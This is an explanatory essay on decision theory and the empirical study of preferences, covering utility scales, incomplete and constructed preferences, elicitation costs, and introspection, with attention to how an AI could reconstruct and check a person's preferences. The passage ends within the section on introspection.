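# Can a person's preferences be fully mapped, and how can that person check an AI's reconstruction of them?

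## What preferences and utility functions are

A preference is a person's ranking of one option above another, all things considered. Economists, philosophers and computer scientists use preferences to explain what people choose, to predict what they will choose next, and to judge whether a decision has left them better off. People find out their own preferences mostly by asking themselves what they want or by looking back at what they have chosen. AI systems can now build a model, or reconstruction, of a person's preferences from their answers, messages, purchases or other records. Decision theory, the study of the reasoning behind choices, provides the vocabulary needed to discuss whether a person has a complete set of preferences to model and how they could tell if the model is right.

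The meaning of "utility" has changed. For Jeremy Bentham and the other classical utilitarians, it meant pleasure or happiness. Around 1900, the economist Vilfredo Pareto objected that nobody could measure pleasure accurately, and that social scientists should only compare which things a person ranks above others. In 1938, Paul Samuelson wanted to go further and define preference by choice alone, with no mention of mental states. Most economists did not follow him, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006). Today, "preference" usually means a comparative judgement in someone's mind, and "utility" means a number that records it.

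### Ranking options

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* gives the example of a traveller who prefers a holiday in Cardiff to one in Bangkok, and Bangkok to Amsterdam. If she ranked two of the cities equally, she would be indifferent between them. Indifference is different from having no view, because she has compared the two and judged neither better.

A person's preferences over a set of options are complete if, for any two options in the set, she prefers one or is indifferent between them. They are transitive if, whenever she finds one option at least as good as a second and the second at least as good as a third, she also finds the first at least as good as the third. If she prefers Bangkok to Amsterdam and Cardiff to Bangkok, transitivity requires her to prefer Cardiff to Amsterdam. If she preferred Amsterdam to Cardiff instead, a travel agent could exploit her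 circular preferences with what decision theorists call a money pump. Starting with a ticket to Amsterdam, she would pay a small fee to swap it for Bangkok, another to swap Bangkok for Cardiff, and another to swap Cardiff for Amsterdam. She would end up with the ticket she started with, having paid three fees.

"All things considered" makes this notion of preference wider than the everyday one. *Rationality, Preferences, and Utility Theory*, a chapter on the foundations of economics, gives the example of Bonnie, who in ordinary English might prefer an evening with friends and yet stay at home because she promised to babysit. Economists would say that she preferred to stay at home, since the promise is among the things she weighed. The chapter also notes that few people prefer coffee to beer in every situation. The same person may want coffee with cereal at seven in the morning and beer on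 a hot afternoon after mowing the lawn. A person therefore ranks whole situations, described to include everything that matters to her.

People violate transitivity quite easily. In *Models in Microeconomic Theory*, Osborne and Rubinstein (2023) report on a questionnaire that asked people to compare all 36 pairs of nine holiday packages. They checked each of the 84 possible sets of three packages and counted a violation wherever the three answers were inconsistent. Only 15% of the roughly 1,300 sets of answers contained no violation, and the median respondent had six. A quarter of the respondents violated transitivity on a set in which two of the packages were the same weekend in Paris with its features listed in a different order. Almost everyone called those two equally good when comparing them directly, but some gave inconsistent answers when comparing each with the third package. Osborne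 and Rubinstein chose a long and exhausting questionnaire, so the 15% doesn't estimate how consistent people are in daily life, and they remark that people tend to change their answers when someone points out that their preferences form a circle. Still, anyone who builds a ranking from a person's raw answers will have to decide which answers to treat as mistakes. The standard theory also assumes completeness, which is in more serious doubt because a person may have no view at all on some comparisons.

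### From a ranking to numbers

A utility function assigns a number to each option so that preferred options get higher numbers and options on a level get the same number. For any finite set, a complete and transitive ranking is enough to guarantee that one exists, and the proof that Osborne and Rubinstein give is also a recipe. Take whatever is at the bottom of the ranking and give it a 1. Strike it out, give a 2 to whatever is now at the bottom, and carry on until nothing remains. Amsterdam gets 1, Bangkok 2 and Cardiff 3. (On infinite sets the recipe can fail, and economists add a further condition to exclude the awkward cases.)

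Utility of this sort is ordinal, meaning that only the order of the numbers matters. The numbers 1, 4 and 5 would describe the traveller's preferences just as well, and so would −17, 0 and 1,000. Cardiff has a 3 because she ranks it highest, and the 3 doesn't measure how much she would enjoy it.

When outcomes are uncertain, however, the order of a person's preferences isn't enough to determine what she should do. In the umbrella example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice*, a walker thinks there is a 60% chance of rain. She would most like to be dry without an umbrella, then dry with one, then wet. If those outcomes have utilities of 10, 5 and 0, taking the umbrella yields 5 for certain, while leaving it has an expected utility of 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4, so she should take it. If the utilities are instead 8, 4 and 2, the order is the same,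 but taking the umbrella yields 4 and leaving it has an expected utility of 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 8 = 4.4, so she should leave it at home.

The expected utility of a choice is calculated by multiplying the utility of each possible outcome by its probability and adding up the results. Two people can agree about which outcomes are better and still have good reason to act differently, because they disagree about *how much* better those outcomes are. A useful utility function therefore has to represent the size of these differences as well as the ranking.

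Frank Ramsey in the 1920s, and John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern in 1944, worked out how to measure utility with lotteries. The traveller can choose either Bangkok for certain or a lottery that gives her Cardiff with probability p and Amsterdam otherwise. She will take Bangkok when p is low and the lottery when p is high. If she is indifferent when p is 3/4, and we set the utility of Amsterdam at 0 and that of Cardiff at 1, then Bangkok has the same utility as the lottery, which is 3/4 × 1 + 1/4 × 0 = 0.75. If she were instead indifferent when p is 1/10, Bangkok's utility would be 0.1, only slightly higher than Amsterdam's.

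This procedure assumes that she evaluates lotteries by their expected utility. Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that she can be described this way if her preferences over lotteries are complete and transitive and meet some further conditions, including independence and continuity. Independence requires that if two lotteries differ in only one prize, her preference between the lotteries matches her preference between the prizes. *Rationality, Preferences, and Utility Theory* illustrates an odd consequence of continuity with a man who prefers $100 to $10, and $10 to slow fatal torture. Continuity implies that some gamble between $100 and the torture, with a small enough chance of torture, is worth at least $10 to him. It is not at all obvious that refusing every such gamble would be irrational. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on rivals to expected utility, *Normative Theories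 of Rational Choice* (2022), lists further difficulties, including imprecise probabilities, aversion to risk, and goods that are hard to measure on one scale. Expected utility is still the prevailing theory of how to pursue given ends, and most attempts to put numbers on a person's preferences start from it.

### Why there is no single "real" utility function

Setting Amsterdam at 0 and Cardiff at 1 was arbitrary. Someone else might have chosen 1 and 5, and Bangkok, three quarters of the way up the scale, would then have come out at 4. If the original function is u, the new one is 4u + 1. A lottery with even chances of Amsterdam and Cardiff has an expected utility of 0.5 under the original function and 3 under the new one, so both rank it below Bangkok.

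| Function | Amsterdam | Bangkok | Cardiff | Even chance of Amsterdam or Cardiff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| u | 0 | 0.75 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 4u + 1 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 3 |

Both rows put Cardiff first, then Bangkok, then the lottery, then Amsterdam. The same holds for any a·u + b, provided that a is above 0. Take a lottery with probability p of outcome x and 1 − p of outcome y:

p·(a·u(x) + b) + (1 − p)·(a·u(y) + b) = a·(p·u(x) + (1 − p)·u(y)) + b

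Each lottery's new expected utility is its old one multiplied by a, plus b, so the ranking of lotteries stays the same. Celsius and Fahrenheit are related in this way. Their zeros and units differ, but the warmer of two days has the higher temperature on both scales.

Changing the scale preserves the ratios between gaps in utility, but not the ratios between the utilities themselves. In both rows, the step from Amsterdam to Bangkok is three times the step from Bangkok to Cardiff. Cardiff's utility is 1.33 times Bangkok's in the top row and 1.25 times in the bottom row, and neither ratio is meaningful. A person's "real utility function" can therefore mean, at most, a family of functions that differ only in a and b. Two AI systems might report quite different numbers for the same person and still agree completely about her preferences. She couldn't check a single utility reported without the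 others.

The numbers also can't be used to compare one person with another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on decision theory points out that two people could give identical answers about every one of these lotteries even if one would be thrilled with Cardiff and the other merely considers it the least bad option.

### Where the evidence comes from

Nobody observes a preference directly. A stated preference is what a person says she prefers, in an answer, a rating or written instructions. It can cover options she won't face, such as a painting in a museum she will never visit. AI developers use stated preferences when they ask people which of two outputs is better and fit a reward function to the replies. "Reward function" is the machine-learning name for the utility function that developers assume an agent is pursuing.

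A revealed preference is one that an observer infers from a person's choices. The inference requires an assumption about what the person believed at the time. Romeo takes poison when he could have eloped with Juliet, but nobody concludes that he preferred death to eloping, because he thought she was dead. Inverse reinforcement learning automates this kind of inference by searching for a reward function that would explain observed behaviour. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues object in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) that such methods usually assume a person's preferences are complete and unchanging.

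Introspection is a person's own examination of what she wants and why. Steele and Stefánsson (2015) single it out in *Notes to Decision Theory* as evidence that separates the first-person view of a decision from the third-person view. An outside system has access only to what she reports of her introspection, and she may report it badly or keep it to herself.

### Four things a reconstruction can be right about

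Nadia has a free Thursday evening and four ways to spend it: the gym, a television series, dinner with friends, or a long phone call to her father that she has been putting off. At lunch she tells a colleague she would prefer the gym, but at seven she puts on the series. She would have looked back on dinner with the most satisfaction. If she had thought it through calmly with the relevant facts in mind, including how much the calls mean to her father, she would have judged that phoning him was the best use of the evening, even though she would not have enjoyed it much.

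A reconstruction's target is the fact it is meant to match. For Nadia, the target could be her next answer, her next choice, her later satisfaction or her judgement on reflection. Four models, each with a different one of these targets, could name four different activities and each be right about its own target. The definition of preference does not settle which target to use. An economist who holds that preferences determine choices will say that by seven o'clock Nadia preferred the series, while a philosopher who thinks of a preference as a considered judgement may reply that she acted against her preference.

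The targets also differ in how far anyone can observe them. By the end of the evening, Nadia's answer and her choice have both been observed. Her satisfaction can be observed only for the series, because she didn't spend the evening in any of the other three ways. Her judgement on reflection depends on how much information and thinking time reflection is taken to require. It is also uncertain how far that judgement would still be hers. In *Preferences*, a thesis outline on preferences under full information, Vallinder asks in what sense such idealised preferences are the same as the ones the person held before.

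It is therefore incomplete to say that a system predicts someone "accurately" without saying what it predicts. A model trained on Nadia's viewing history might predict that she will choose the series every Thursday and almost always be right. That wouldn't be evidence that it could predict which kind of evening she would be glad to have had.

### What "fully mapped" and "accurate" would require

To map a person's preferences fully, someone would first have to specify the set of options in as much detail as the person cares about. The map would then have to show, for every pair of options, which one she prefers or that she is indifferent. To cover risky choices, it would also have to include lotteries over those options, which means determining her utility function except for its zero point and unit. This is possible only if she has a preference or is indifferent for every pair, her preferences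 don't form cycles, and they stay stable long enough for someone to discover them. In a weaker sense, her preferences could be fully mapped even if they were incomplete, as long as the map correctly marked the pairs where she neither prefers one option nor is indifferent.

In practice, a map of any substantial size has to be a model that extends a small number of her answers to pairs nobody has asked her about, and it may extend them wrongly. A set of n options contains n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so asking about every pair takes 36 questions for nine options and 499,500 for a thousand. Transitivity lets a surveyor infer many comparisons from others, so a good sorting procedure can rank a thousand options with fewer than 10,000 questions. But options that differ in ten features, with ten possible levels each, number ten billion, which is too many to rank even by sorting.

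To count as accurate, a reconstruction must agree with a named target, over a stated range of situations and at a stated time, and it must be tested on facts the model did not have when it made its prediction. It can be accurate in this sense without being a full map. A model could correctly predict nearly everything Nadia will put in her shopping basket this month without containing anything about whether she would rather move to another city.

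## Whether a complete map of one person's preferences can exist

A person may not have a complete ranking of preferences to map, and if the ranking has gaps, more questions won't fill them. Even if it is complete, finding it might take more questions than she would be willing to answer.

### Two careers and a small pay rise

The philosopher Joseph Raz imagined someone who could have a successful career as either a lawyer or a clarinettist. Even if she prefers neither after months of thought, she may not be indifferent between them. If she were, the offer of a slightly higher salary as a lawyer would make her prefer the law, but many people in her position would be just as torn as before.

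Ruth Chang called this the small-improvement argument. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Incommensurable Values* presents it for values, but it applies equally to preferences. Let A be the legal career, A+ the legal career with the pay rise, and B the musical career.

1. She prefers neither A nor B to the other.
2. She prefers A+ to A.
3. She does not prefer A+ to B.
4. So she is not indifferent between A and B.

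The fourth line follows by transitivity. If she valued A and B equally and preferred A+ to A, she would have to prefer A+ to B, which contradicts the third line. Since she also doesn't prefer either career, her preferences are incomplete.

Raz and Chang were asking which career is better, but an older version of the argument is about what a person prefers. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Leonard Savage hinted at this version in 1954, and Duncan Luce, who credited Howard Raiffa, stated it fully in 1958. The conclusion about value can hold without the one about preferences. Wlodek Rabinowicz holds that two things are "on a par" in value when it is permissible to prefer either of them. Someone who settled on a permissible preference for every such pair would have a complete ranking, even though the values themselves didn't dictate it. Hard-to-compare values can therefore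 help explain why a person's preferences are incomplete, but they don't make incomplete preferences inevitable.

Raz concluded that the two careers are incomparable. Chang (2002), in *The possibility of parity*, argues that parity is a fourth way of comparing things, alongside better, worse and equal. Her example compares the creativity of Mozart and Michelangelo. She imagines a series of sculptors, each slightly less creative than the last, starting with Michelangelo and ending with someone plainly less creative than Mozart, and so comparable with him. She argues that a small difference between neighbours in the series can't turn a comparable pair into an incomparable one, so Mozart must be comparable with Michelangelo too. Boot rejects this reasoning and sides with Raz. For someone mapping preferences, the dispute is mostly about how to label the pair, since on either view the person has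 no preference and isn't indifferent.

Two other replies matter more. Some philosophers say that the person prefers one option or is indifferent, but hasn't been able to work out which. Others say that it is vague whether she prefers A, as it can be vague whether a man with thinning hair is bald. If the first group is right, more thought or better questions could complete the map. If the second is right, the map needs to mark some pairs as vague, and there is nothing further to discover about those pairs.

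Messerli and Reuter (2016), in *Hard cases of comparison*, tested the argument on ordinary people. They asked 99 participants to compare careers as a lawyer and an artist, and another 97 to compare careers at two similar law firms. They then added two days of holiday to one option. Among participants who had at first called neither option better, 78.6% of those comparing law and art still did so after the bonus, compared with 9.8% of those comparing the two firms. In a second study, which compared an evening of sport with an evening with friends and used a one-dollar bonus, 60% still called neither option better.

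Messerli and Reuter think that ignorance explains this badly, because people know quite well what sport and friends are like, and because a bonus ought to settle a choice that was merely too close to call. But the bonus might not settle it if a person's uncertainty about her own preference outweighs two days of holiday. Only 20 of the 99 participants showed the full pattern that the argument requires. Of the 42 who started without a preference, 33 still had none when the bonus was added, and 20 of those 33 also said that law with the bonus was better than law without it. The other 13 may have found two days too trivial to matter. In a third study, the researchers asked 71 people who had no preference between law and architecture how many extra days of holiday would decide it. The average answer was about nine, which suggests that these gaps in preference, if they are gaps, are limited in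 size.

### A set of utility functions

Aumann (1962), in *Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom*, considered completeness perhaps the most questionable of the standard assumptions about preference. People break all of them in practice, but he thought the others were at least plausible as ideals. He could not see why rationality should require someone to rank options that she will never face, or that are too complicated for her to have any feeling about. For example, she might prefer cocoa to a lottery with a 75% chance of coffee and a 25% chance of tea, but prefer the lottery if those chances were swapped. She might still be unwilling to name the exact chance at which she would switch.

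Much of utility theory survives without completeness. A single utility function can still give a higher number to whichever option she prefers, but the inference no longer runs backwards, because one option may have a higher number than another without her preferring it. (Aumann's correction of 1964 repaired one of the original theorems, which was false as first stated.) Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok, in *Expected Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom*, describe such a person more fully by giving her a whole set of utility functions, U. She finds lottery p at least as good as lottery q exactly when p does at least as well under every function in the set:

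p ≽ q if and only if E[u(p)] ≥ E[u(q)] for all u in U

If the functions in U rank two lotteries in different orders, she neither prefers one to the other nor is indifferent between them. If U contains only one function, this is von Neumann and Morgenstern's ordinary theory. Suppose the would-be lawyer's set contains two functions, one giving more weight to security and the other to music.

| Option | Security function | Music function |
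|---|---|---|
| Lawyer | 0.70 | 0.40 |
| Lawyer with a small pay rise | 0.72 | 0.42 |
| Lawyer with a huge pay rise | 0.95 | 0.65 |
| Clarinettist | 0.50 | 0.60 |

Both functions rank law with the small rise above law with no rise, so she prefers the small rise. They rank law and music in opposite orders, with or without the small rise, so she has no preference between them. Both functions rank law above music only with the huge rise, so only then does she prefer law.

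A map of this person's preferences could be perfectly accurate, but only if it consisted of the set. Replacing the set with a single function would attribute preferences to her that she doesn't have. An AI system that reported only the left-hand column would rank law above music without indicating that this part of the ranking came from the choice of model.

One objection is that gaps in preferences make people exploitable. Someone who has the legal career with the pay rise (A+) might swap it for B, because she doesn't prefer A+ to B, and then swap B for the legal career without the pay rise (A), because she doesn't prefer B to A. She would end up with A, which she ranks below A+. She can protect herself by remembering what she has given up and refusing any swap that would leave her with something she ranks below it. But then whether she accepts A depends on what she had earlier, and an observer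 who saw only the last offer would misread her refusal as a preference for B over A.

### When people may answer "I don't know"

Most experiments on choice force participants to choose, so they cannot directly reveal gaps in their preferences. In *Revealed Incomplete Preferences*, Nielsen and Rigotti (2022) let participants decline to choose. More than 1,300 people took part online in versions of a lottery experiment. In the main version, the payoffs depended on whether a dictionary's word of the day on a future date would be a verb. One lottery paid $2 if it was and $14 if it wasn't. Participants could rank one lottery higher, call the two equally good, or say they did not know.

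The researchers estimated each participant's preferences from her answers, then paid her according to the choice the estimate predicted she would make on a question she never saw. This gave her a reason to answer when she knew what she wanted, without encouraging her to guess when she didn't.

In the main sample, 39% of participants said at least once that they did not know which option they preferred. They gave this answer in only about 3% of all comparisons, and those who ever gave it did so in about 7% of theirs. When Nielsen and Rigotti made the options more complex and ambiguous, the share of participants who gave it at least once rose to 76%. Among people who were certain how likely a verb was, 36% still gave this answer, compared with 43% of those who were uncertain, so doubt about the dictionary was not the main cause. The researchers conclude that participants were mostly unsure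 of their tastes, which here means how much risk they were willing to take.

The same people also made the comparisons without the option of declining, and 95% of them contradicted, at least once, a strict preference they had stated when they could decline. Nielsen and Rigotti count these reversals as indirect signs of incompleteness, which brings the share of participants with any sign of it to 98%. That is a generous reading, because slips and passing moods also produce reversals. In its favour, the reversals clustered on the questions where other participants had said they didn't know. But people probably slip more often on difficult questions too, so the 39% is the safer figure.

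Other experiments also give mixed results. *Revealed preferences under uncertainty* (2019) reports that about half of participants behaved as a model with incomplete preferences predicts. Halevy, Walker-Jones and Zrill (2025), in *Difficult Decisions*, found that even flexible models of complete preferences often could not explain participants' choices. By contrast, Adeney, in *Motivating Mixtures*, tested rival explanations of why people mix their choices between two options and found that randomness in choice accounted for most of the mixing and incomplete preferences for a small share. The three results differ on how common incomplete preferences are, but none gives a reason to assume that everyone's preferences are complete.

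### Answers that depend on the question

A person may also state a definite preference that she made up only when asked. Psychologists call such preferences constructed, meaning that people put them together from whatever the question brings to mind.

The classic evidence is the preference reversal, which Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic reported in 1971 in *Reversals of Preference between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*. They offered people pairs of bets with similar average winnings, one with a high chance of a modest prize and the other with a low chance of a large one. People chose between the two, and separately named the lowest price at which they would sell each. Of 173 participants, 127 put a higher price on the long shot in every pair where they had chosen the safer bet. Someone who prefers the safer bet should put the higher price on it, if each selling price is worth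 as much to her as the bet itself.

The economists David Grether and Charles Plott suspected that the finding was an artefact of careless psychology experiments. In *Economic Theory of Choice and the Preference Reversal Phenomenon* (1979), they listed the explanations that would let economists ignore it and designed experiments to test them. One pair of bets offered a 35/36 chance of winning $4 or an 11/36 chance of winning $16, with small losses otherwise. Reversals were at least as common when participants played for real money.

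It's less clear what reversals show. Edi Karni and Zvi Safra pointed out in 1987 that the usual method of eliciting a selling price works only for people who satisfy the independence condition, and many people don't. Amos Tversky, Slovic and Daniel Kahneman concluded in 1990 that most reversals come from overpricing the long shot, presumably because a question about money draws attention to the size of the prize. If so, a person's choices might still fit a single ranking, and her prices would reflect it inaccurately. Someone mapping her preferences would need a reason from outside her answers to trust her choices more than her prices.

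In *Coherent Arbitrariness* (2003), Dan Ariely, George Loewenstein and Drazen Prelec asked 55 business students whether they would buy various goods at a price equal to the last two digits of their social security number, and then asked for the most they would pay. Students whose digits were in the top fifth offered an average of $56 for a cordless keyboard, and those in the bottom fifth offered $16. Yet nearly everyone valued the keyboard above a cordless trackball, and a fine wine above an ordinary one. The students ranked the goods sensibly even though the prices they offered were partly arbitrary.

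Later experiments have found weaker anchoring. In 2012, Drew Fudenberg, David Levine and Zacharias Maniadis found very little with everyday goods and lotteries. Two years later, Maniadis, Fabio Tufano and John List repeated another of the original experiments, in which people named a price for listening to unpleasant noises, and found a much smaller effect. The original results therefore don't reliably show how far a random anchor usually moves a price. The distinction between order and level is still useful. A student may rank the goods reliably and yet have no settled view about whether she would rather have the keyboard or $30. Her later answers may also be shaped by her first, so their consistency doesn't show that she had a preference before the first question.

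The simplest check is to ask a person the same question again. Agranov and Ortoleva (2015), in *Stochastic Choice and Preferences for Randomization*, gave 80 students ten choices between lotteries. One choice was between a lottery that paid 10 or 90 tokens with equal chances and one that paid 32, 45, 45 or 56. The researchers asked each question several times, spaced well apart, and 90% of the students changed their answer to at least one. Because forgetfulness or a change of mood could explain this, the researchers later asked questions three times in a row and told the students about the repetition. Even then, 71% changed an answer.

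Nearly all the changes came on questions where neither lottery was clearly better. In an earlier part of the experiment, 29% of the students paid a small fee at least once to let a simulated coin decide. Of those who varied their answers in the consecutive repetitions, 79% said they did it on purpose, typically to hedge or diversify. Agranov and Ortoleva also repeated one question with stakes ten times higher, and half of the participants changed their answers. The share was 34% for choices about when to receive money and 42% for choices about how to divide money between people.

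Not all of these changes of answer are evidence of incomplete preferences. In the model that Agranov and Ortoleva think fits best, a cautious person considers several utility functions and judges each lottery by the one that gives it the lowest value. Her preferences are complete, but she may prefer a mixture of two lotteries to either one, and she can get that mixture by alternating her answers. A surveyor would misread her by recording only her last answer as a preference for one lottery, or by treating the changes as mistakes.

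### Discovering preferences through practice

Plott, who had failed to eliminate preference reversals, later proposed the more hopeful discovered preference hypothesis (1996). He argued that people have stable preferences but don't have immediate access to them. Their first responses to an unfamiliar task are impulsive. With practice, feedback and something at stake, their choices become more consistent and start to reflect what they really want. If he is right, the anomalies come from questioning people before they have had this experience, and a patient researcher could still find a stable ranking.

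*Choice, deferral, and consistency* (2022) compared participants who had to choose with participants who could put off choosing. Those who had to choose showed signs of learning their preferences by introspection alone, and seem to have become more consistent as the experiment went on. Among those who could defer, most departures from standard theory were hesitations, and a model with transitive but incomplete preferences generally described this group better than one with complete preferences.

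Agranov and Ortoleva looked for discovery in their data and did not find it, since 71% of their students were still changing answers late in the session. But this was hardly a fair test of Plott's idea, because the session lasted only about 45 minutes and the students received no feedback on their winnings until the end. His hypothesis is most plausible for choices that people make often and whose results they soon feel, such as what to have for breakfast. It applies much less well to choosing a career, which most people do only a few times, without ever finding out how the alternative would have gone.

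### Experiences that change the ranking

Some choices also change the person who makes them. In *Transformative Experience* (2014), L. A. Paul calls an experience transformative if it teaches a person what it is like, which she could not have known without having it, and changes what she most cares about. Her main example is having a first child. Paul argues that a woman can't rationally decide whether to have one by imagining how it would feel, because she can't know in advance what being a parent would be like for her or which preferences she would have afterwards.

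Richard Pettigrew replies that this is uncertainty, which decision theory already handles. The woman can treat her future utilities as unknown quantities and estimate them from the reports of people like her. Suppose that life without a child has a utility of 7 for her, and that she thinks parenthood has a 70% chance of having a utility of 10 and a 30% chance of having a utility of 2. The expected utility of parenthood is then 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 2 = 7.6, which is more than 7, so she should have the child. The calculation requires a common scale for her present self, her possible future selves and perhaps the parents she consults, but utility functions don't provide one. Paul's own worry is that someone who makes such a decision from other people's averages is no longer deciding from her own point of view. She suggests that the woman could instead ask whether she wants to find out who she would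 become.

Even with good forecasts, the woman would have to decide which preferences count if her present ones conflict with those she would acquire. Pettigrew's *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019) proposes combining them in a weighted average, but her present preferences don't obviously determine the weights.

Paul's argument is less of a problem for a map of what someone prefers *today*. A woman may firmly prefer not to have children without knowing what having them would be like, and a map can record that preference. But the preference can't be assumed to last if she has a child, and it may be a poor guide to what she would later be glad of. At some of the most important points in a person's life, acting on a map of their preferences may make it out of date.

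### How many questions a map needs

Suppose a person's preferences have no gaps, are consistent, and never change. Asking about all 499,500 pairs of a thousand options, at ten seconds each, would take nearly 58 days without sleep. Sorting the options is far quicker. Merge sort, a standard method, never needs more than 8,977 comparisons, which would take about 25 hours at the same pace. No method can guarantee the full order in fewer than 8,530 comparisons, because a thousand options can come in 1,000! different orders (1,000 × 999 × 998 and so on down to 1), and one answer can at best halve the number of orders still possible. The base-2 logarithm of 1,000! is about 8,529.4.

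The saving in questions depends heavily on the answers being right. To insert one more option into a sorted list of about a thousand, the person compares it with the middle option, then with the middle of the half her answer indicates, and so on for about ten questions. If she answers wrongly 5% of the time, the chance that all ten answers are right is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. A wrong first answer can put the option hundreds of places from where it belongs. Sorting also takes more questions when she has no preference between some options. If she has none between A and B, and none between B and C, she may still prefer A to C or C to A, so she has to compare them directly.

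Options with many features soon become too numerous even for sorting. Flats that differ in thirty yes/no features, such as a balcony, a lift or a nearby station, come in 2³⁰ possible kinds, or 1,073,741,824. But suppose that each feature adds a fixed amount to a flat's utility, whatever else the flat has:

u(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₃₀x₃₀

Each x is 1 if the flat has the feature and 0 if it doesn't, and each w is the feature's weight. Thirty weights now determine the ranking of more than a billion flats. If pairs of features can also interact, each pair needs its own number, which adds 30 × 29 / 2 = 435 numbers.

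| Assumption about the features | Numbers to estimate |
|---|---|
| None | 1,073,741,824 |
| Each feature adds a fixed amount | 30 |
| Pairs of features can also interact | 465 |
| Groups of three can also interact | 4,525 |

The additive assumption greatly reduces the number of questions a person has to answer, but it can be badly wrong. Suppose being near the station adds 5 to a flat's utility, a parking space adds 4 and a garden adds 6. An additive model gives 9 to a flat with both the station and the parking, and ranks it above a flat with only a garden. But a person who lives by the station may not need a car. If the two features together are worth only 5.5 to her, she prefers the garden. The model would get this pair wrong even if she had answered every question about single features perfectly. Adding all 435 pairwise interactions would fix this error but require many more questions,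 and the model would still miss cases where three features matter only in combination.

### Choosing the next question

Adaptive questioning uses each answer to choose the next question, so it needs fewer questions. The simplest case is the lottery method for measuring utility. Suppose the traveller who is considering Cardiff and Amsterdam is now offered Dublin. On the scale where Amsterdam is 0 and Cardiff is 1, Dublin's utility is 0.6, but the questioner doesn't know this. The questioner first offers her a choice between Dublin and a lottery with an equal chance of Cardiff or Amsterdam. She chooses Dublin, so its utility is above 0.5. When the chance of Cardiff is raised to 75%, she chooses the lottery, so Dublin's utility is below 0.75. She chooses the lottery again at 62.5%, and Dublin at 56.25%. These four answers place Dublin's utility between 0.5625 and 0.625, and six more would narrow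 the range to about a thousandth.

The same idea works for the thirty weights. The program starts with every combination of weights it treats as possible. If the person prefers a flat with only a balcony to one with only a lift and a storeroom, then the balcony's weight must exceed the other two added together, and the program discards every combination where it doesn't. It then looks for a question where either answer would eliminate about half of the remaining combinations. Even with perfect questions, placing each of thirty weights at one of a hundred levels takes at least 200 yes/no answers, or about half an hour at ten seconds each. Including all the pairwise interactions raises the minimum to 3,090 answers, or more than eight and a half hours.

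Strict elimination is fragile because one mistaken answer can permanently rule out the correct weights. A more careful program assigns a probability to each combination of weights and lowers it when an answer contradicts that combination, without ruling it out, so the program can recover from occasional mistakes. This does not help much when the person has no precise point at which they switch from one option to the other. Agranov and Ortoleva (2023), in *Ranges of Randomization*, gave participants lists of questions in which one option stayed fixed and the other gradually improved, and let them randomise on any line. Most participants randomised in most questions, over very wide ranges of values. Insisting on a choice at every step would still produce a utility to three decimal places, but some of those decimals would be noise. Allowing "I don't know" as an answer produces a less precise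 but more accurate range.

### What a finite set of choices can establish

Even a very large set of answers leaves many rankings possible. A person who picks one of two options may have been just as happy with the other, so her choices cannot rule out that she is indifferent among all the options. *Recovering Preferences from Finite Data* (Chambers, Echenique and Lambert, 2019) examines when the remaining uncertainty shrinks to zero as the number of questions grows.

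Their first theorem concerns someone who never makes mistakes. The questioner must use a set of options that comes as close as you like to every possible option, and must eventually ask about every pair in that set. The questioner must also decide in advance which rankings are candidates. Each candidate has to be "locally strict", which means that whenever it ranks x at least as high as y, there are options very close to x and y where the one near x ranks strictly above the one near y. The candidates must also form a closed set, so that a sequence of them can't converge on a ranking outside it. Under these conditions, and some technical ones on the options, any sequence of candidate rankings that fit the growing list of answers converges on the person's own ranking. If the set weren't closed, a questioner could find rankings that fit every answer so far and yet get closer to complete indifference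 as the number of answers grows.

The second theorem allows for mistakes. On each pair, the person must be more likely to pick the option she prefers than the other one, but the questioner doesn't need to know how often she errs. The questioner chooses the candidate ranking that contradicts the fewest of her answers. With enough randomly drawn questions, that ranking will probably be as close to her true ranking as the questioner wants.

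A third theorem bounds how many questions are enough, provided that the class of candidates isn't so flexible that it can fit every possible pattern of answers to arbitrarily many questions. The bound grows in proportion to

(1/r²) × ln(1/δ)

where δ is the acceptable chance of missing the target. The quantity r is the smallest drop in the expected share of her choices that a ranking can explain, when it differs from her own by more than the questioner will tolerate. Cutting the chance of failure from 5% to 0.25% only doubles the bound, but halving r quadruples it. Confidence is cheap, and telling apart two rankings that would lead to nearly the same choices is expensive.

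The proofs take for granted that the person has a complete and continuous preference, and that it stays fixed throughout. They therefore can't be evidence that she has one. Local strictness also rules out the most natural way of squeezing the would-be lawyer into the theory. If a surveyor recorded her lack of preference between law and music as indifference, the indifference would have to persist when either career became slightly better or worse. Local strictness forbids exactly this, since some pair of nearby options must always have a strict winner. (It isn't a defect in the mathematics, which is about a different sort of person.)

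### Full rankings and useful approximations

A person probably has no complete ranking of everything they might care about. The small-improvement argument gives a good reason to expect gaps, and a substantial minority of people report them even between simple gambles for a few dollars. Lives and careers are probably no easier to rank. But nobody has shown that a particular person can't have complete preferences over a small set of familiar options, and many people may well have them.

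Most practical uses need much less than a full ranking. Someone choosing among 300 flats can find her favourite in 299 comparisons by keeping the better of two each time, whereas putting all 300 in order takes at least 2,042. She could make even fewer comparisons if an additive model with a few interactions first removed the flats she would obviously reject. The model can order the bottom two hundred wrongly without affecting her choice, but it has to be right about the flats near the top and leave the choice to her where she has no preference between them. It should also be tested on real flats that combine several of the features, where an additive model is most likely to fail. It will not account for one of the flats being next door to her sister unless someone asked about that.

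## What people can learn about their preferences by introspection

A map built from a person's answers can only be as good as her knowledge of what she wants. Suppose that when Nadia told her colleague at lunch that she would prefer the gym that evening, she added that she had been sitting all day and that exercise would cheer her up. She has said that she wants to go, why she wants to, and how she will feel if she does. Each of these claims could be false while the other two are true. She may want to go mainly because a friend mentioned going, and she may come home in the same mood.

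### Why a person wants something

Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, argued that people have little or no direct access to the mental processes behind their choices. When someone asks them why they chose something, they think of what would plausibly cause such a choice and report that. The reason they give is often correct, but they arrive at it by guessing, as a stranger might.

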